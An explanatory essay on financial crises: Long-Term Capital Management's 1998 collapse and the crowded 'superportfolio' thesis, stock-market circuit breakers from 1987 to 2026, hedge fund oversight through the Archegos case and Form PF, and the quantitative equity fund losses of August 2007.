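
The partners also prepared for events too rare for the model to capture. They worked out what would happen if stock markets crashed, China devalued its currency, or Europe's plan for a single currency failed. They in effect bought insurance against an Italian default, set aside cash in case lenders demanded larger margins, and required investors to leave their money in for at least three years. Several of them knew the history of the 1987 crash well. One partner, David Mullins, had helped run the Brady task force, and the fund employed Gérard Gennotte,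 who had helped develop the model in which buyers mistake mechanical sales for informed ones.

Long-Term Capital Management's partners assumed that if price gaps widened, other traders would see a bargain and buy. They did not expect their competitors to get out of the trades at the same time.

### July to September 1998

In 1997 the financial group Travelers took over Salomon Brothers. Salomon's US arbitrage desk, which Meriwether's group had once made famous, lost about $200 million in the first half of 1998, and on 7 July the company announced it was closing the desk. Costas Kaplanis, Salomon's head of global arbitrage, told MacKenzie that the staff who sold the desk's positions were not accountable for the resulting losses, so they sold faster than they otherwise would have. Their selling moved prices against everyone with similar trades. By 31 July LTCM's capital had fallen about 15%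 since the start of the year, to $4.1 billion.

On 17 August Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on its rouble debt. Traders knew that Russia was in trouble but had expected it to print the money it owed. LTCM lost little in Russia, but other institutions lost a great deal, including about $1.3 billion at Credit Suisse. Some of them sold unrelated investments to raise cash. A hedge fund failed, and false rumours spread that Lehman Brothers would be next. Investors all over the world sold securities that were risky or hard to sell, and bought the safest and most easily traded ones, such as new Treasury bonds. LTCM had mostly bought the riskier, less easily traded securities and sold the safer ones.

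On 21 August, LTCM lost $550 million in a single day, as swap spreads jumped in the United States and Britain and two companies called off a merger that it had bet on. Over the whole month it lost $1.8 billion, which was about 1.4% of its assets but 44% of its capital. That left it with $2.3 billion of capital and about $125 billion of assets, or about 54 times its capital.

The fund still had cash to spare, and its trades looked more profitable than ever. On 2 September Meriwether faxed investors a letter reporting the loss and asking for more money. The letter was on the internet within minutes, and other firms began to prepare for LTCM's failure.

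LTCM and the banks it traded with passed collateral back and forth as prices changed. This worked well when everyone agreed on the prices. By September some of LTCM's securities hardly traded, so the banks could choose from a wide range of plausible prices. They chose prices that were bad for LTCM, because each bank wanted to hold as much collateral as possible if the fund collapsed. According to Eric Rosenfeld, one of LTCM's partners, unfavourable prices for stock-index options alone cost the fund about $1 billion, nearly half of its losses that month.

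By 22 September the fund had $600 million left, according to Sungard's *Case Study* (2006). LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose a total of $3–5 billion if it defaulted. Four of them began planning a joint rescue, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York invited the main creditors to its offices. On 23 September the insurer AIG, the bank Goldman Sachs and the investor Warren Buffett offered to buy out the owners for $250 million and put in $4 billion, but the offer fell through. That evening 14 firms agreed to invest $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund.

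The New York Fed encouraged the deal but contributed no public money. The previous owners kept 10%, worth about $400 million. The new owners sold the positions gradually, finishing by December 1999, and made a profit, according to an earlier article by MacKenzie in the London Review of Books.

### The superportfolio

MacKenzie argues that other firms had imitated LTCM so widely that together they held a "superportfolio" of overlapping positions. One bank might hold only LTCM's swap trades and another only its share trades, but LTCM lost money whenever any of these firms sold.

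Copying had started in the 1980s. Richard Roll, an economist who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs from 1985 to 1987, told MacKenzie that less expert firms watched what Meriwether's group bought and then adjusted their own models until those bonds looked cheap. Similar models could lead firms to the same trades, and copying trades could also make their models more similar.

LTCM's success intensified the copying. Managers at other firms asked their traders why they weren't making similar profits. In January 1998 a new hedge fund raised $700 million in a month from people LTCM had turned away. LTCM tried to hide its trades by placing the two halves of each with different banks, but a bank that saw one half could often guess the other. Many traders found the same opportunities without copying anyone, because they used similar methods. Kaplanis called the results "consensus trades".

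These traders had different reasons for selling in August. Kaplanis described a large British bank that had bet on British swap spreads but gave up the trade because its senior managers could not tolerate the losses. Hedge funds feared that clients would withdraw their money, and some banks' value-at-risk limits forced traders to cut positions after a loss.

Evidence outside MacKenzie's interviews also supports the overlap. Duarte and colleagues list Salomon, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, BankAmerica, Barclays and the hedge fund D.E. Shaw as firms with major losses on swap spreads in 1998. Swap spreads were also LTCM's largest source of losses, at $1.6 billion.

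### Testing the idea on prices

LTCM usually owned the riskier or less liquid security in a pair and shorted the safer one, so a general rush to safety would have hurt it much as sales by its imitators would. To tell these two causes apart, MacKenzie looked for pairs in which LTCM had done the reverse, and for groups of similar securities of which it held only some.

Swap spreads allow both comparisons. A rush to safety should have widened them everywhere. But if imitators were closing LTCM's trades, spreads should have widened most where the fund had bet on narrowing, and least where it had bet on widening. The figures below are averages in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

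| Country | LTCM's bet on the swap spread | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Narrower | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| United States | Narrower | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| Japan | Neutral overall | 34 | 41 | 7 |
| France | Wider | 17 | 23 | 6 |

The spreads widened much more in Britain and the United States, as the thesis implies. The evidence from France is less convincing, because the French spread started so low. It rose by 35%, compared with 21% in Japan, although closing LTCM's trade should have pushed the French spread down.

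Options show a similar pattern. LTCM had sold five-year options on the main American, British, French, German and Swiss share indexes, but not on Japan's Nikkei. The volatility implied by the prices of such options rose by between 7.1 and 9.5 percentage points in those five markets, and by 4.7 in Japan.

American bonds may be the best example. LTCM owned bonds backed by commercial mortgages and rated AAA, the top credit rating. Their yields rose by 23 basis points relative to Libor, while yields on lower-rated corporate bonds rose by only 3. Investors who only wanted safety would have had no reason to demand a much larger rise in yield on the safer bonds, though the mortgage bonds may have been harder to sell.

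MacKenzie had price data for nine of LTCM's 13 major positions. He judged the price movements of all nine consistent with the superportfolio thesis, and those of five inconsistent with a rush to safety alone. The data came from JWM Partners, the firm Meriwether founded after LTCM, whose partners had an interest in an explanation that blamed imitators. Nobody knows exactly what the imitators held, so MacKenzie used LTCM's portfolio as a stand-in for theirs.

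Some trades lost money although they had no clear connection with Russia. Royal Dutch and Shell split the profits of a single oil group 60 to 40, so their share prices should have kept a nearly fixed ratio. In 1997, Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than that ratio implied, for reasons that probably included tax. LTCM bought Shell and shorted Royal Dutch, a trade well known among arbitrageurs. The premium rose above 17% in the crisis and disappeared in 2001, as one would expect after a fire sale.

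### Leverage and underestimated risk

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, blames the fund itself, arguing that it severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short period of history and concentrated its bets. It also used the same estimates of volatility and correlation to choose its positions and to measure their risk. Trades whose prices had been stable by luck would have looked safe, so the fund would have bought more of them, and its portfolio would have been riskier than the fund estimated.

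A convergence trade is very sensitive to such errors. If two bonds are equally volatile and have a correlation of ρ, the volatility of the difference between them is √(2(1 − ρ)) times that of either bond. This multiple is 0.32 at a correlation of 0.95 and 0.63 at 0.80, so a modest fall in the correlation doubles the risk. Sungard reports, partly from Jorion's work, that the correlation between corporate bonds of different quality had recently been 0.90–0.95 and fell to 0.80 in the crisis. A longer history would have shown that it had been as low as 0.75 in 1992.

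Duarte and colleagues' results also suggest that leverage of 25 was dangerous for some trades. In their data, a ten-year swap-spread strategy needed almost $16 of capital per $100 to keep its volatility at 10% a year. Leverage of 25 would have left it with only $4 and raised its volatility to about 40%. LTCM relied on diversification to reduce that volatility.

A wrong correlation alone can't explain the size of the August loss. LTCM's model put the volatility of its capital at 14.5% a year, or about 4.2% a month. With 13 equal positions, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 would increase monthly volatility to about 6%. LTCM lost 44%, more than seven times that amount, so the individual trades must also have moved much further than it had allowed for.

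MacKenzie replies that leverage explains why the fund was vulnerable, but not why prices moved as they did. He adds that the fund's leverage in early 1998 was about the same as the average for the five largest US investment banks at the end of that year. This comparison understates LTCM's risk. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets thought the fund's exposure to some market risks was several times that of the big dealers' trading portfolios, and an investment bank has other income to draw on.

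His main point still stands, because high leverage at one fund can't explain why swap spreads widened so much more in London than in Tokyo, though leverage across all the firms with the same trades might. *A Leverage-Based Measure of Financial Instability* (Adrian, Borowiecki and Tepper, 2014) calculates the smallest market that can support a given amount of investor borrowing, based on how readily people without debt buy when prices fall. By that reasoning, LTCM's leverage became more dangerous as other borrowers joined its trades, even if LTCM changed nothing.

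### The rush for liquid assets

The Working Group found that LTCM was less diversified than it looked, because most of its trades were bets that the extra return on risky or illiquid securities would shrink. Sungard likewise describes the fund as one huge bet on the price of liquidity. On this account, LTCM's trades failed together because investors everywhere suddenly wanted safe assets, and the trades would have failed even if nobody had copied them.

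Krishnamurthy's data on Treasury bonds support this. The gap between new and old bonds tended to be wide when investors were paying extra for Treasury bills over commercial paper, which is short-term company debt that is very hard to sell before it comes due. Both gaps widened in the autumn of 1998. The cost of borrowing the new bond also rose, although it should have fallen if arbitrageurs were simply abandoning the trade and returning borrowed bonds. Krishnamurthy leaves open how much of the widening came from a shortage of arbitrageurs' capital.

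Liquidity explains the Treasury trade well, but not the differences MacKenzie found between similar markets. It also doesn't easily explain why price gaps stayed wide. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times in the autumn of 1998 and confidence returned, but many of the gaps were still large more than a year later. In an earlier article, MacKenzie attributes this partly to the leading investment banks having almost entirely stopped convergence trading.

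He also compares 1998 with the aftermath of the terrorist attacks of September 2001, when investors again rushed into safe assets. JWM Partners held trades broadly similar to LTCM's and roughly broke even that month. His interviewees estimated that firms had perhaps a tenth as much capital in such trades in 2001 as in 1998. However, JWM used less leverage than LTCM had, so the comparison supports Jorion's explanation as well.

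### Trading against a known position

Some of the September losses came more from LTCM's reputation than from its trades. The fund owned a small amount of hurricane bonds, which lose value if a major hurricane strikes. Their price fell 20% on 2 September, the day Meriwether sent his letter, although the weather outlook had not changed. Rumours also exaggerated the size of some of the fund's other holdings. After the crisis, someone offered to buy six times as many Danish mortgage bonds as it had ever owned.

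The clearest evidence is the economist Fang Cai's study of Chicago futures trading, which MacKenzie describes. LTCM had bet against Treasury bond futures and had to buy them back through its broker, Bear Stearns. Cai found that other traders tended to buy a minute or two before Bear Stearns did, so LTCM paid more. Their trading was legal, and they may simply have noticed the broker's staff arriving to trade.

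MacKenzie accepts that his price test can't separate trading that exploited LTCM's weakness from sales by imitators, because both move the prices of whatever LTCM owned. His table of swap spreads compares early summer with September, when both were probably happening. The timing of LTCM's losses is a better guide to the cause. LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August, before the letter made its weakness public, so traders exploiting that weakness can explain little of that loss. In September, those traders and the banks that were choosing the prices could take much of what LTCM had left.

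## Trading halts and hedge fund oversight after 1987 and 1998

After the 1987 crash, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall steeply. A trading halt could have done little for the hedge fund LTCM in 1998, because many of its trades were private contracts with banks. Officials instead looked for ways to limit how much hedge funds could borrow.

### Circuit breakers and their thresholds

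The Brady task force wanted trading halts to give buyers time to find out why prices had fallen, and brokers and clearinghouses time to collect what traders owed. The table shows the main versions of the market-wide rule.

| In force from | Index | Falls that trigger a halt | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 points; 400 points | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| 1997 | Dow | 350 points; 550 points | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
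| 1998 | Dow | 10%; 20%; 30% | Up to 1 hour; up to 2 hours; rest of the day |
| 2013 | S&P 500 | 7%; 13%; 20% | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |

Under the current rules, which JD Supra summarises, a 7% fall halts trading only if it happens before 3:25 p.m.

The thresholds for halting trading were set in points, so they shrank as a percentage of the Dow as the market rose. In 1988, 250 points was about 12% of the Dow, but by October 1997 even 350 points was only about 4.5%. The Dow fell that far on the afternoon of 27 October 1997, after heavy losses in Asia, and trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, the Dow lost another 200 points in under 25 minutes, triggering a second halt that closed the market for the day. The total fall was 7.2%, a third of the fall on 19 October 1987, and the Dow regained more than half of it the next day. The exchanges then moved to much wider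 thresholds.

Those thresholds were too wide to halt trading during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 index futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed many of the contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

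Futures fell about 5% in under five minutes. An automatic mechanism in Chicago then paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover, although the program went on selling for several more minutes. The market was mainly short of buyers, and the brief pause was apparently enough to bring them back. Meanwhile, some shares in New York had traded for a cent. The market-wide breaker wasn't triggered because the Dow fell by at most about 9%, and even a 10% fall would not have halted trading so late in the day. IEX (2020), a US stock exchange, describes a consensus afterwards that a halt would have been better. Regulators lowered the breaker's thresholds and based them on the broader S&P 500 instead of the Dow.

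They also introduced price limits for individual shares. A large company's shares can't normally trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

On 24 August 2015 these pauses made matters worse for exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like shares but represent a basket of other securities. Arbitrageurs normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its basket. That morning many shares opened late or paused, so arbitrageurs couldn't tell what the baskets were worth, and many stayed away. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded about a quarter below its previous close, while the index was down about 5%. Trading paused 1,278 times that day, in 471 shares and funds.

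### The magnet effect

A halt that traders can see coming may also encourage selling, which is known as the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 6%, a halt is due at 7%, and a fund has to raise cash by the evening. If trading were certain to continue, the fund could wait for a better price. With a halt so close, it may sell at once and help push the market down to 7%.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen and colleagues, 2024; summarised in Kim, 2025) models how the prospect of a trading halt affects prices. Two investors disagree about a share's prospects, and the more optimistic one borrows to own more of it. Neither can adjust a position during a halt, so the optimist has to repay the debt before trading stops, and the price drops towards what the pessimist would pay. As the price nears the threshold that triggers a halt, it becomes more volatile and a halt becomes more likely.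 Data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 supported the model's main predictions. In the model, a circuit breaker usually leaves investors worse off overall, but it can help when many of them are trading on irrational beliefs.

China had the worst experience with a circuit breaker. On 1 January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both levels on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and its loss reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

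The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry. But investors also had other reasons to sell that week, since China's currency was falling and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The episode is therefore better evidence against setting two thresholds close together than against halts in general.

### Did halts calm markets in 2020?

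Before 2020 the US market-wide circuit breaker had halted trading on only one day, in 1997, according to the law firm Sidley. As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, it halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 fell 7%. On the first three days prices rose slightly when trading resumed, then fell again, and the index closed down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0%. On 18 March it closed down 5.2%. The index did not reach the 13% threshold for a second halt on any of the four days.

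The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, studied the four halts and judged them effective. In its data, selling pressure eased and returns stabilised after trading resumed, though Investment Executive notes that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, an academic study, also found wider gaps, along with higher volatility, immediately after the halts. But it found that traders bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, roughly as the Brady task force had hoped.

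This evidence is encouraging but thin. It comes from only four halts, all within eight trading days, and researchers had no US shares that kept trading to use as a comparison. Some of the selling might have eased without a halt.

The exchanges' study also found that traders held back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect, as Global Trading reports. However, three of the four halts came within about five minutes of the opening, after selling had built up overnight, so traders had little time to rush to sell before trading stopped. The trading firm Optiver argues in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that the halts worked well but that shares and futures need matching rules before the market opens.

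South Korea has since had many more halts. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the Kospi, falls 8%, does so again at 15%, and closes for the day at 20% (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). Kim (2026) counts only six Kospi halts before 2026 and five more that year by late June. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports the exchange's tenth halt of the year on 6 November.

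The halts had mixed results. On 9 March the fall eased after the halt, according to The Financial News' *KOSPI Falls 6% but Trims Losses After Circuit Breaker* (2026). After a halt on 7 July, the Kospi closed 4.9% down and lost another 5.4% on the next trading day. Analysts cited by The Financial News (2026) blamed weak sentiment and margin calls for the continued selling. Korea also has a milder measure, the "sidecar", which suspends only computerised program trading, for five minutes. Lee (2026) counted 43 sidecars in the Kospi by the end of July and reported that shares had often kept falling until a full halt.

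Many Korean investors had bought shares with borrowed money. *KOSPI rout pushes forced stock sales to highest level* (Jun, 2026) reported that forced sales of such holdings reached their highest level in nearly three years in June. A 20-minute halt gives other people time to decide whether to buy, but it doesn't help an investor who must repay a broker by the next morning. The US halts of 2020 had the same limitation. On 9 March, the day of the first halt, clearinghouses around the world called on members for about $140 billion to cover losses on the members' positions, according to a later review by international regulators.

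### Leaving discipline to lenders

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets saw excessive leverage as the main policy problem exposed by LTCM, but its 1999 report proposed no direct limit on hedge funds' borrowing. The Congressional Research Service, in *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue*, explains that the group considered market discipline the best defence. Lenders would lose money if a fund failed, so they had a reason to demand information and adequate margin. The group recommended more disclosure by hedge funds and their lenders, better risk measurement, and wider powers for regulators to monitor the unregulated affiliates of securities firms.

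It also feared that direct regulation would be expensive and ineffective and would drive funds offshore, according to American Banker's *Clinton Panel*. If disclosure failed to improve discipline, capital requirements for hedge funds remained an option.

This plan was weak because it relied on the lenders who had just failed to restrain LTCM. In *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, also criticised regulators for examining firms one at a time and neglecting the connections between them. Even a lender with perfect records of its own dealings with LTCM would not have known how many other firms held the same trades.

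Little of the plan became law. Bank supervisors tightened their guidance on lending to hedge funds, but a bill to make the largest funds disclose more never passed. In 2005 Congress adopted one of the group's proposals, strengthening lenders' right to close out certain contracts and sell the collateral as soon as a borrower goes bankrupt. Ordinary creditors have to wait for the bankruptcy court. Letting these lenders sell immediately protects each of them, but it also makes a fire sale more likely.

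### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the trader Bill Hwang, tested lenders' discipline in March 2021. It made large bets on a few companies through total return swaps, in which a bank pays its client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank a fee and any loss. This let Archegos bet on far more shares than it could afford to buy. Because a bank usually buys the share to protect itself, the banks appeared as the owners. At its peak, Archegos had about $36 billion of capital and $160 billion of positions.

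One of Archegos's largest bets was on the media company ViacomCBS, whose shares fell 23% on 24 March after the company announced a sale of new shares. The next day Archegos could not meet its margin calls. Its banks discussed winding down the positions together, as LTCM's creditors had done, but could not agree. Several began selling large blocks of shares, and on 26 March ViacomCBS fell another 27%. Goldman Sachs, which sold early, reported no significant loss. Together the banks lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

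An investigation that Credit Suisse commissioned from the law firm Paul, Weiss found that the bank had cut the margin on Archegos's swaps to 7.5%, which allows leverage of about 13 to 1. The bank also calculated the margin from each position's original value, so the margin did not grow as share prices rose. Credit Suisse's loss was more than 300 times the $16 million it had earned from Archegos in 2020.

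Archegos had also lied to its banks about its portfolio, which might have misled even a careful lender, and a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. But Credit Suisse itself chose to accept the 7.5% margin, and competition for clients gives banks a continuing reason to accept low margins. The banks lost money on their mistakes, but lender discipline had not restrained the borrowing beforehand. When the banks sold to protect themselves, they pushed prices down further.

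### What regulators can see through Form PF

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave regulators the power to collect data on hedge funds. They used it to create Form PF, a confidential report that investment advisers file on the private funds they manage. Large hedge fund advisers report their funds' long and short positions by type of asset, their borrowing and their exposure to interest rates. Since 2023 they have also had to report some emergencies, such as extreme losses, within 72 hours. Archegos did not have to file Form PF because it managed a single family's money, and it went from its worst losses to default in about two days, less time than the 72-hour deadline allows.

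The form does not list individual trades, so regulators have to infer them. Monin (2026), in *Decomposing Hedge Funds' U.S. Treasury Exposures*, does this for the cash-futures basis trade, in which a fund buys a Treasury bond, mostly with borrowed money, and sells a future on it to profit from a small price gap. For each fund that seems to make this trade, Monin estimates:

basis trade = the smallest of (Treasuries owned, Treasury derivatives sold short, net repo borrowing)

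A fund with $50 billion of Treasuries, $40 billion of futures sold short and $45 billion of net repo borrowing (short-term loans secured by bonds) would count as having a $40 billion basis trade. By this method, hedge funds had about $830 billion in basis trades in September 2025, roughly double the previous peak in early 2020. The 50 largest funds held about 90% of all hedge funds' Treasury exposures.

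Form PF therefore shows some crowded trades quite well. It would have been useful in 1998, when no regulator had comparable figures. But even its data on positions has gaps. An earlier study by the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, found that the form is considerably worse at measuring a fund's risk when the fund uses options.

Regulators have also repeatedly delayed improvements to Form PF. In 2024 they adopted amendments that required more detail, but CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026) postponed them for the fourth time, to 1 July 2027. The agencies acknowledge that they will lack the extra information if a significant market event happens before then. FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline* reports that when the previous delay was announced, SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw objected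 that its aim was to undo the amendments before they took effect.

In April 2026 the agencies proposed to scale back the form. Under the SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026), advisers would have to file only if they managed at least $1 billion in private funds, up from $150 million. The threshold for more detailed reporting on hedge funds would rise from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. The share of hedge fund assets under detailed reporting would fall from about 92% to 81%, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC and CFTC Propose Sweeping Amendments to Form PF* (2026), and advisers would have to report fewer emergencies. The changes would probably have little effect on oversight of the basis trade, which a few very large funds dominate, but a larger effect on oversight of a trade spread across many medium-sized funds.

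More detailed position reports would still omit much of what determines who sells. In March 2025, by Monin's estimate, hedge funds had about $295 billion in a swap-spread trade that was the reverse of LTCM's. When President Trump announced new tariffs in April, swap spreads moved against them. The funds closed about $60 billion of the trade that month and $40 billion in May, but kept the other two-thirds. Filings could have shown beforehand that the trade was crowded, but not which funds had loss limits that would force them to close it.

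Form PF covers some causes of forced selling, including how soon clients can withdraw and when loans come due, but not a fund's internal rules for cutting positions. If the pension funds that used portfolio insurance in 1987 had filed such a form, it would have shown large holdings of shares and little debt, but not the formulas that made them sell.

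## The losses of quantitative equity funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the United States lost heavily within three days. Most were equity market-neutral funds that chose shares by computer, buying some and shorting others in equal amounts so that general market moves cancelled out. The main studies of the episode are by Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who has since studied trading by AI models. The first, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007), cites press reports of month-to-date losses of between 5% and 30%. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, whose own funds also lost money, spoke of 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. If returns followed a bell curve, even one such day should not happen in the lifetime of the universe, so the funds' risk estimates were clearly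 wrong.

### How the funds chose their shares

A quantitative equity fund scores each share, then buys the highest-scoring shares and shorts the lowest-scoring ones. The scores are based on characteristics, known as factors, that have been associated with high returns in the past. Khandani and Lo (2008) built portfolios from five of the best-known factors in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, their second study with that main title.

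| Factor | Score |
|---|---|
| Book-to-market | Accounting value per share ÷ share price |
| Earnings-to-price | Annual earnings per share ÷ share price |
| Cashflow-to-market | Annual cash flow from operations ÷ the company's market value |
| Price momentum | Return over the past year, leaving out the latest month |
| Earnings momentum | Growth in quarterly earnings since a year earlier ÷ the usual variability of that growth |

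Each simulated strategy ranked the companies in the S&P 1500 index on one factor at the end of each month, then bought $1 of the top tenth and shorted $1 of the bottom tenth. If the shares it bought did one percentage point better than the shares it shorted, it gained one cent, whether the first group rose 10.5% and the second rose 9.5%, or the first fell 9.5% and the second fell 10.5%. Real funds combined many factors, and some traded far more often.

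Long-Term Capital Management's rivals had imitated its trades, but quantitative equity funds could end up with similar portfolios without knowing anything about each other. Economists had been publishing evidence on these factors since the early 1980s. Funds that tested ideas on the same historical prices and company accounts tended to find the same patterns. Many managers also used risk models from the same few vendors, including MSCI Barra and Northfield, to balance their portfolios.

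The overlap extended beyond hedge funds to 130/30 funds, a newer product whose managers chose shares in much the same way. For every $100 million a client invested, these funds bought $130 million of shares and shorted $30 million. They managed about $75 billion by 2007.

The funds' reasons for buying a share mattered less than the fact that they all owned it. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys every share with an odd identification number and shorts every share with an even one. The rule is meaningless, but if one large fund that follows it closes its positions quickly, all the others lose money.

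### What a simple simulated fund would have lost

Outsiders could not see what the real funds held, so Khandani and Lo simulated a very simple one in their first study. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better:

position in a share = −(its return yesterday − the average return yesterday) ÷ number of shares

If one share fell 3% yesterday, another rose 3% and the average change was zero, the strategy buys the first and shorts the same amount of the second. This contrarian strategy makes money when prices reverse, as they often do after an impatient buyer or seller pushes them too far. It loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, for example because a large holder needs several days to sell out. Its losses were therefore useful for detecting large liquidations, even though no real fund followed the strategy exactly.

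The strategy's average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006. These figures exclude trading costs, and nobody could have traded almost 4,800 shares every day in 1995, but managers of real funds had noticed the same decline. Funds were using more money to compete for profits from the same small price reversals. In one database, hedge funds of this general type had more than $160 billion at the start of 2007.

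Funds could make up for lower returns with more leverage. For a fund with short positions, Khandani and Lo define leverage as long plus short positions, divided by the fund's capital. The basic strategy has $1 of each for every $1 of capital, so its leverage is 2. To earn as much in a later year as in 1998, it needed

leverage = 2 × 0.57% ÷ that year's average daily return

This comes to leverage of about 8 for 2006 and 9 for 2007. At leverage of 8, the fund has $4 of shares and $4 of short positions for every $1 of capital, so its gains and losses are four times as large as they would be with $1 of each. According to the second study, leverage of 4 to 10 is common among such funds.

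| August 2007 | Contrarian strategy, leverage of 2 | Contrarian strategy, leverage of 8 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

From Tuesday to Thursday the basic strategy lost 6.85%, 7.6 times the standard deviation of its three-day returns in 2006. At 8:1 leverage, it lost more than a quarter of its capital. On Friday it recovered most of the loss.

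Khandani and Lo add up daily returns, and by that measure a fund that kept all its positions would have ended the week down 1.7%. But a fund that halved its positions on Wednesday evening would have lost 7.8%, and one that halved them on Thursday evening would have lost 13.6%. Many real managers reduced their positions before Friday because they or their lenders could not risk a fourth bad day.

Losses also varied with company size. Khandani and Lo divided companies into ten groups by market value and ran the strategy on each. It made money on all three days among the smallest companies, whose shares are too hard for a large fund to trade in bulk, but lost 9.3% in the fourth-smallest group. Medium-sized companies suited these funds because their shares were fairly easy to trade and the strategy had been more profitable with them than with the largest companies.

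The same strategy was almost unaffected by the 1998 crisis. It gained 1.0% on 21 August 1998, the day LTCM lost $550 million. Khandani and Lo suggest this was because few firms then ran both bond arbitrage and equity market-neutral portfolios, and because the equity funds were smaller and had less leverage.

### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo's explanation, which they call the unwind hypothesis, begins with the money that many funds lost in July on American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit. Firms usually take several working days after the end of a month to value their portfolios, so some may have first faced the full July losses around 7 August. A firm with both mortgage investments and an equity market-neutral portfolio could raise cash fastest by closing the equity portfolio, because shares are much easier to sell than mortgage investments.

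The fund sold its shares and bought back those it had shorted, which moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds lost money on Tuesday and Wednesday and cut their positions, by choice or because they had reached their lenders' limits. These trades caused further losses on Wednesday and Thursday.

The stock market as a whole hardly moved on the first two days because the funds were buying as much as they were selling. Suppose a fund has $25 million of capital, $100 million of shares and $100 million of short positions. If other funds' trades lower the price of everything it owns by 3% and raise the price of everything it has shorted by 3%, it loses $6 million, or 24% of its capital. An index with equal amounts of both groups of shares doesn't change.

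The S&P 500 fell almost 3% on Thursday. Khandani and Lo attribute part of this to funds that owned more shares than they shorted and were also reducing risk. Other bad news may also have contributed. The French bank BNP Paribas had stopped withdrawals from three funds with mortgage investments, and central banks were supplying emergency cash to money markets.

Friday's rebound is the best evidence for the hypothesis. If news about the companies had moved prices, there would have been no reason for them to reverse so soon. Khandani and Lo give two possible, compatible reasons for the timing. The funds may have finished selling by Thursday evening, and investors with spare money may have noticed that prices had moved too far. Shares trade on public exchanges, so these investors could see the prices and act on them at once, which had been much harder with LTCM's private contracts.

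### Two bursts of selling

The second study used records of about 805 million trades in S&P 1500 shares from July to September 2007. These trade records suggest that the selling began earlier than the daily figures imply.

If funds were closing portfolios based on the five factors, shares at the top and bottom of the rankings should have traded unusually heavily. Khandani and Lo measured how much of the variation in trading volume across companies could be explained by the rankings. Before July 2007 the figure had never passed 5%. It rose sharply in late July and exceeded 10% in early August. Portfolios based on the three value factors (the first three in the table of factors) had been losing money since the start of July.

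To find the times of day, they simulated a faster version of the contrarian strategy. Every five minutes it bought the tenth of shares that had just fallen most and shorted the tenth that had just risen most. Together with the returns on the factor portfolios, this pointed to two bursts of selling:

- On Wednesday 1 August, from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., portfolios based on book-to-market and earnings-to-price dropped, while the other three gained a little. The sellers had therefore probably owned shares that scored well on the first two factors.
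- On Monday 6 August, from the opening at 9:30 a.m. until about 1:00 p.m., the pressure was greatest among financial companies at the extremes of the book-to-market and earnings-momentum rankings. For the first time since the trading data began in July, the five-minute strategy lost money over the whole day.

Neither burst caused losses as large as those on Wednesday 8 August. In the first three days of August, the five-minute strategy had earned about 0.05% per trade on average. On the 8th it lost 0.19% per trade, with losses in every industry and company size.

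Khandani and Lo conjecture that the same amount of selling moved prices much further on August 8th because many hedge funds with very fast trading systems had withdrawn from the market. By 2007, these funds were doing much of the work of market makers. After losses on the 6th and 7th, they could tell that someone still had a lot to sell. The New York Stock Exchange's specialists had a duty to keep trading in such conditions, but hedge funds could stop whenever they liked.

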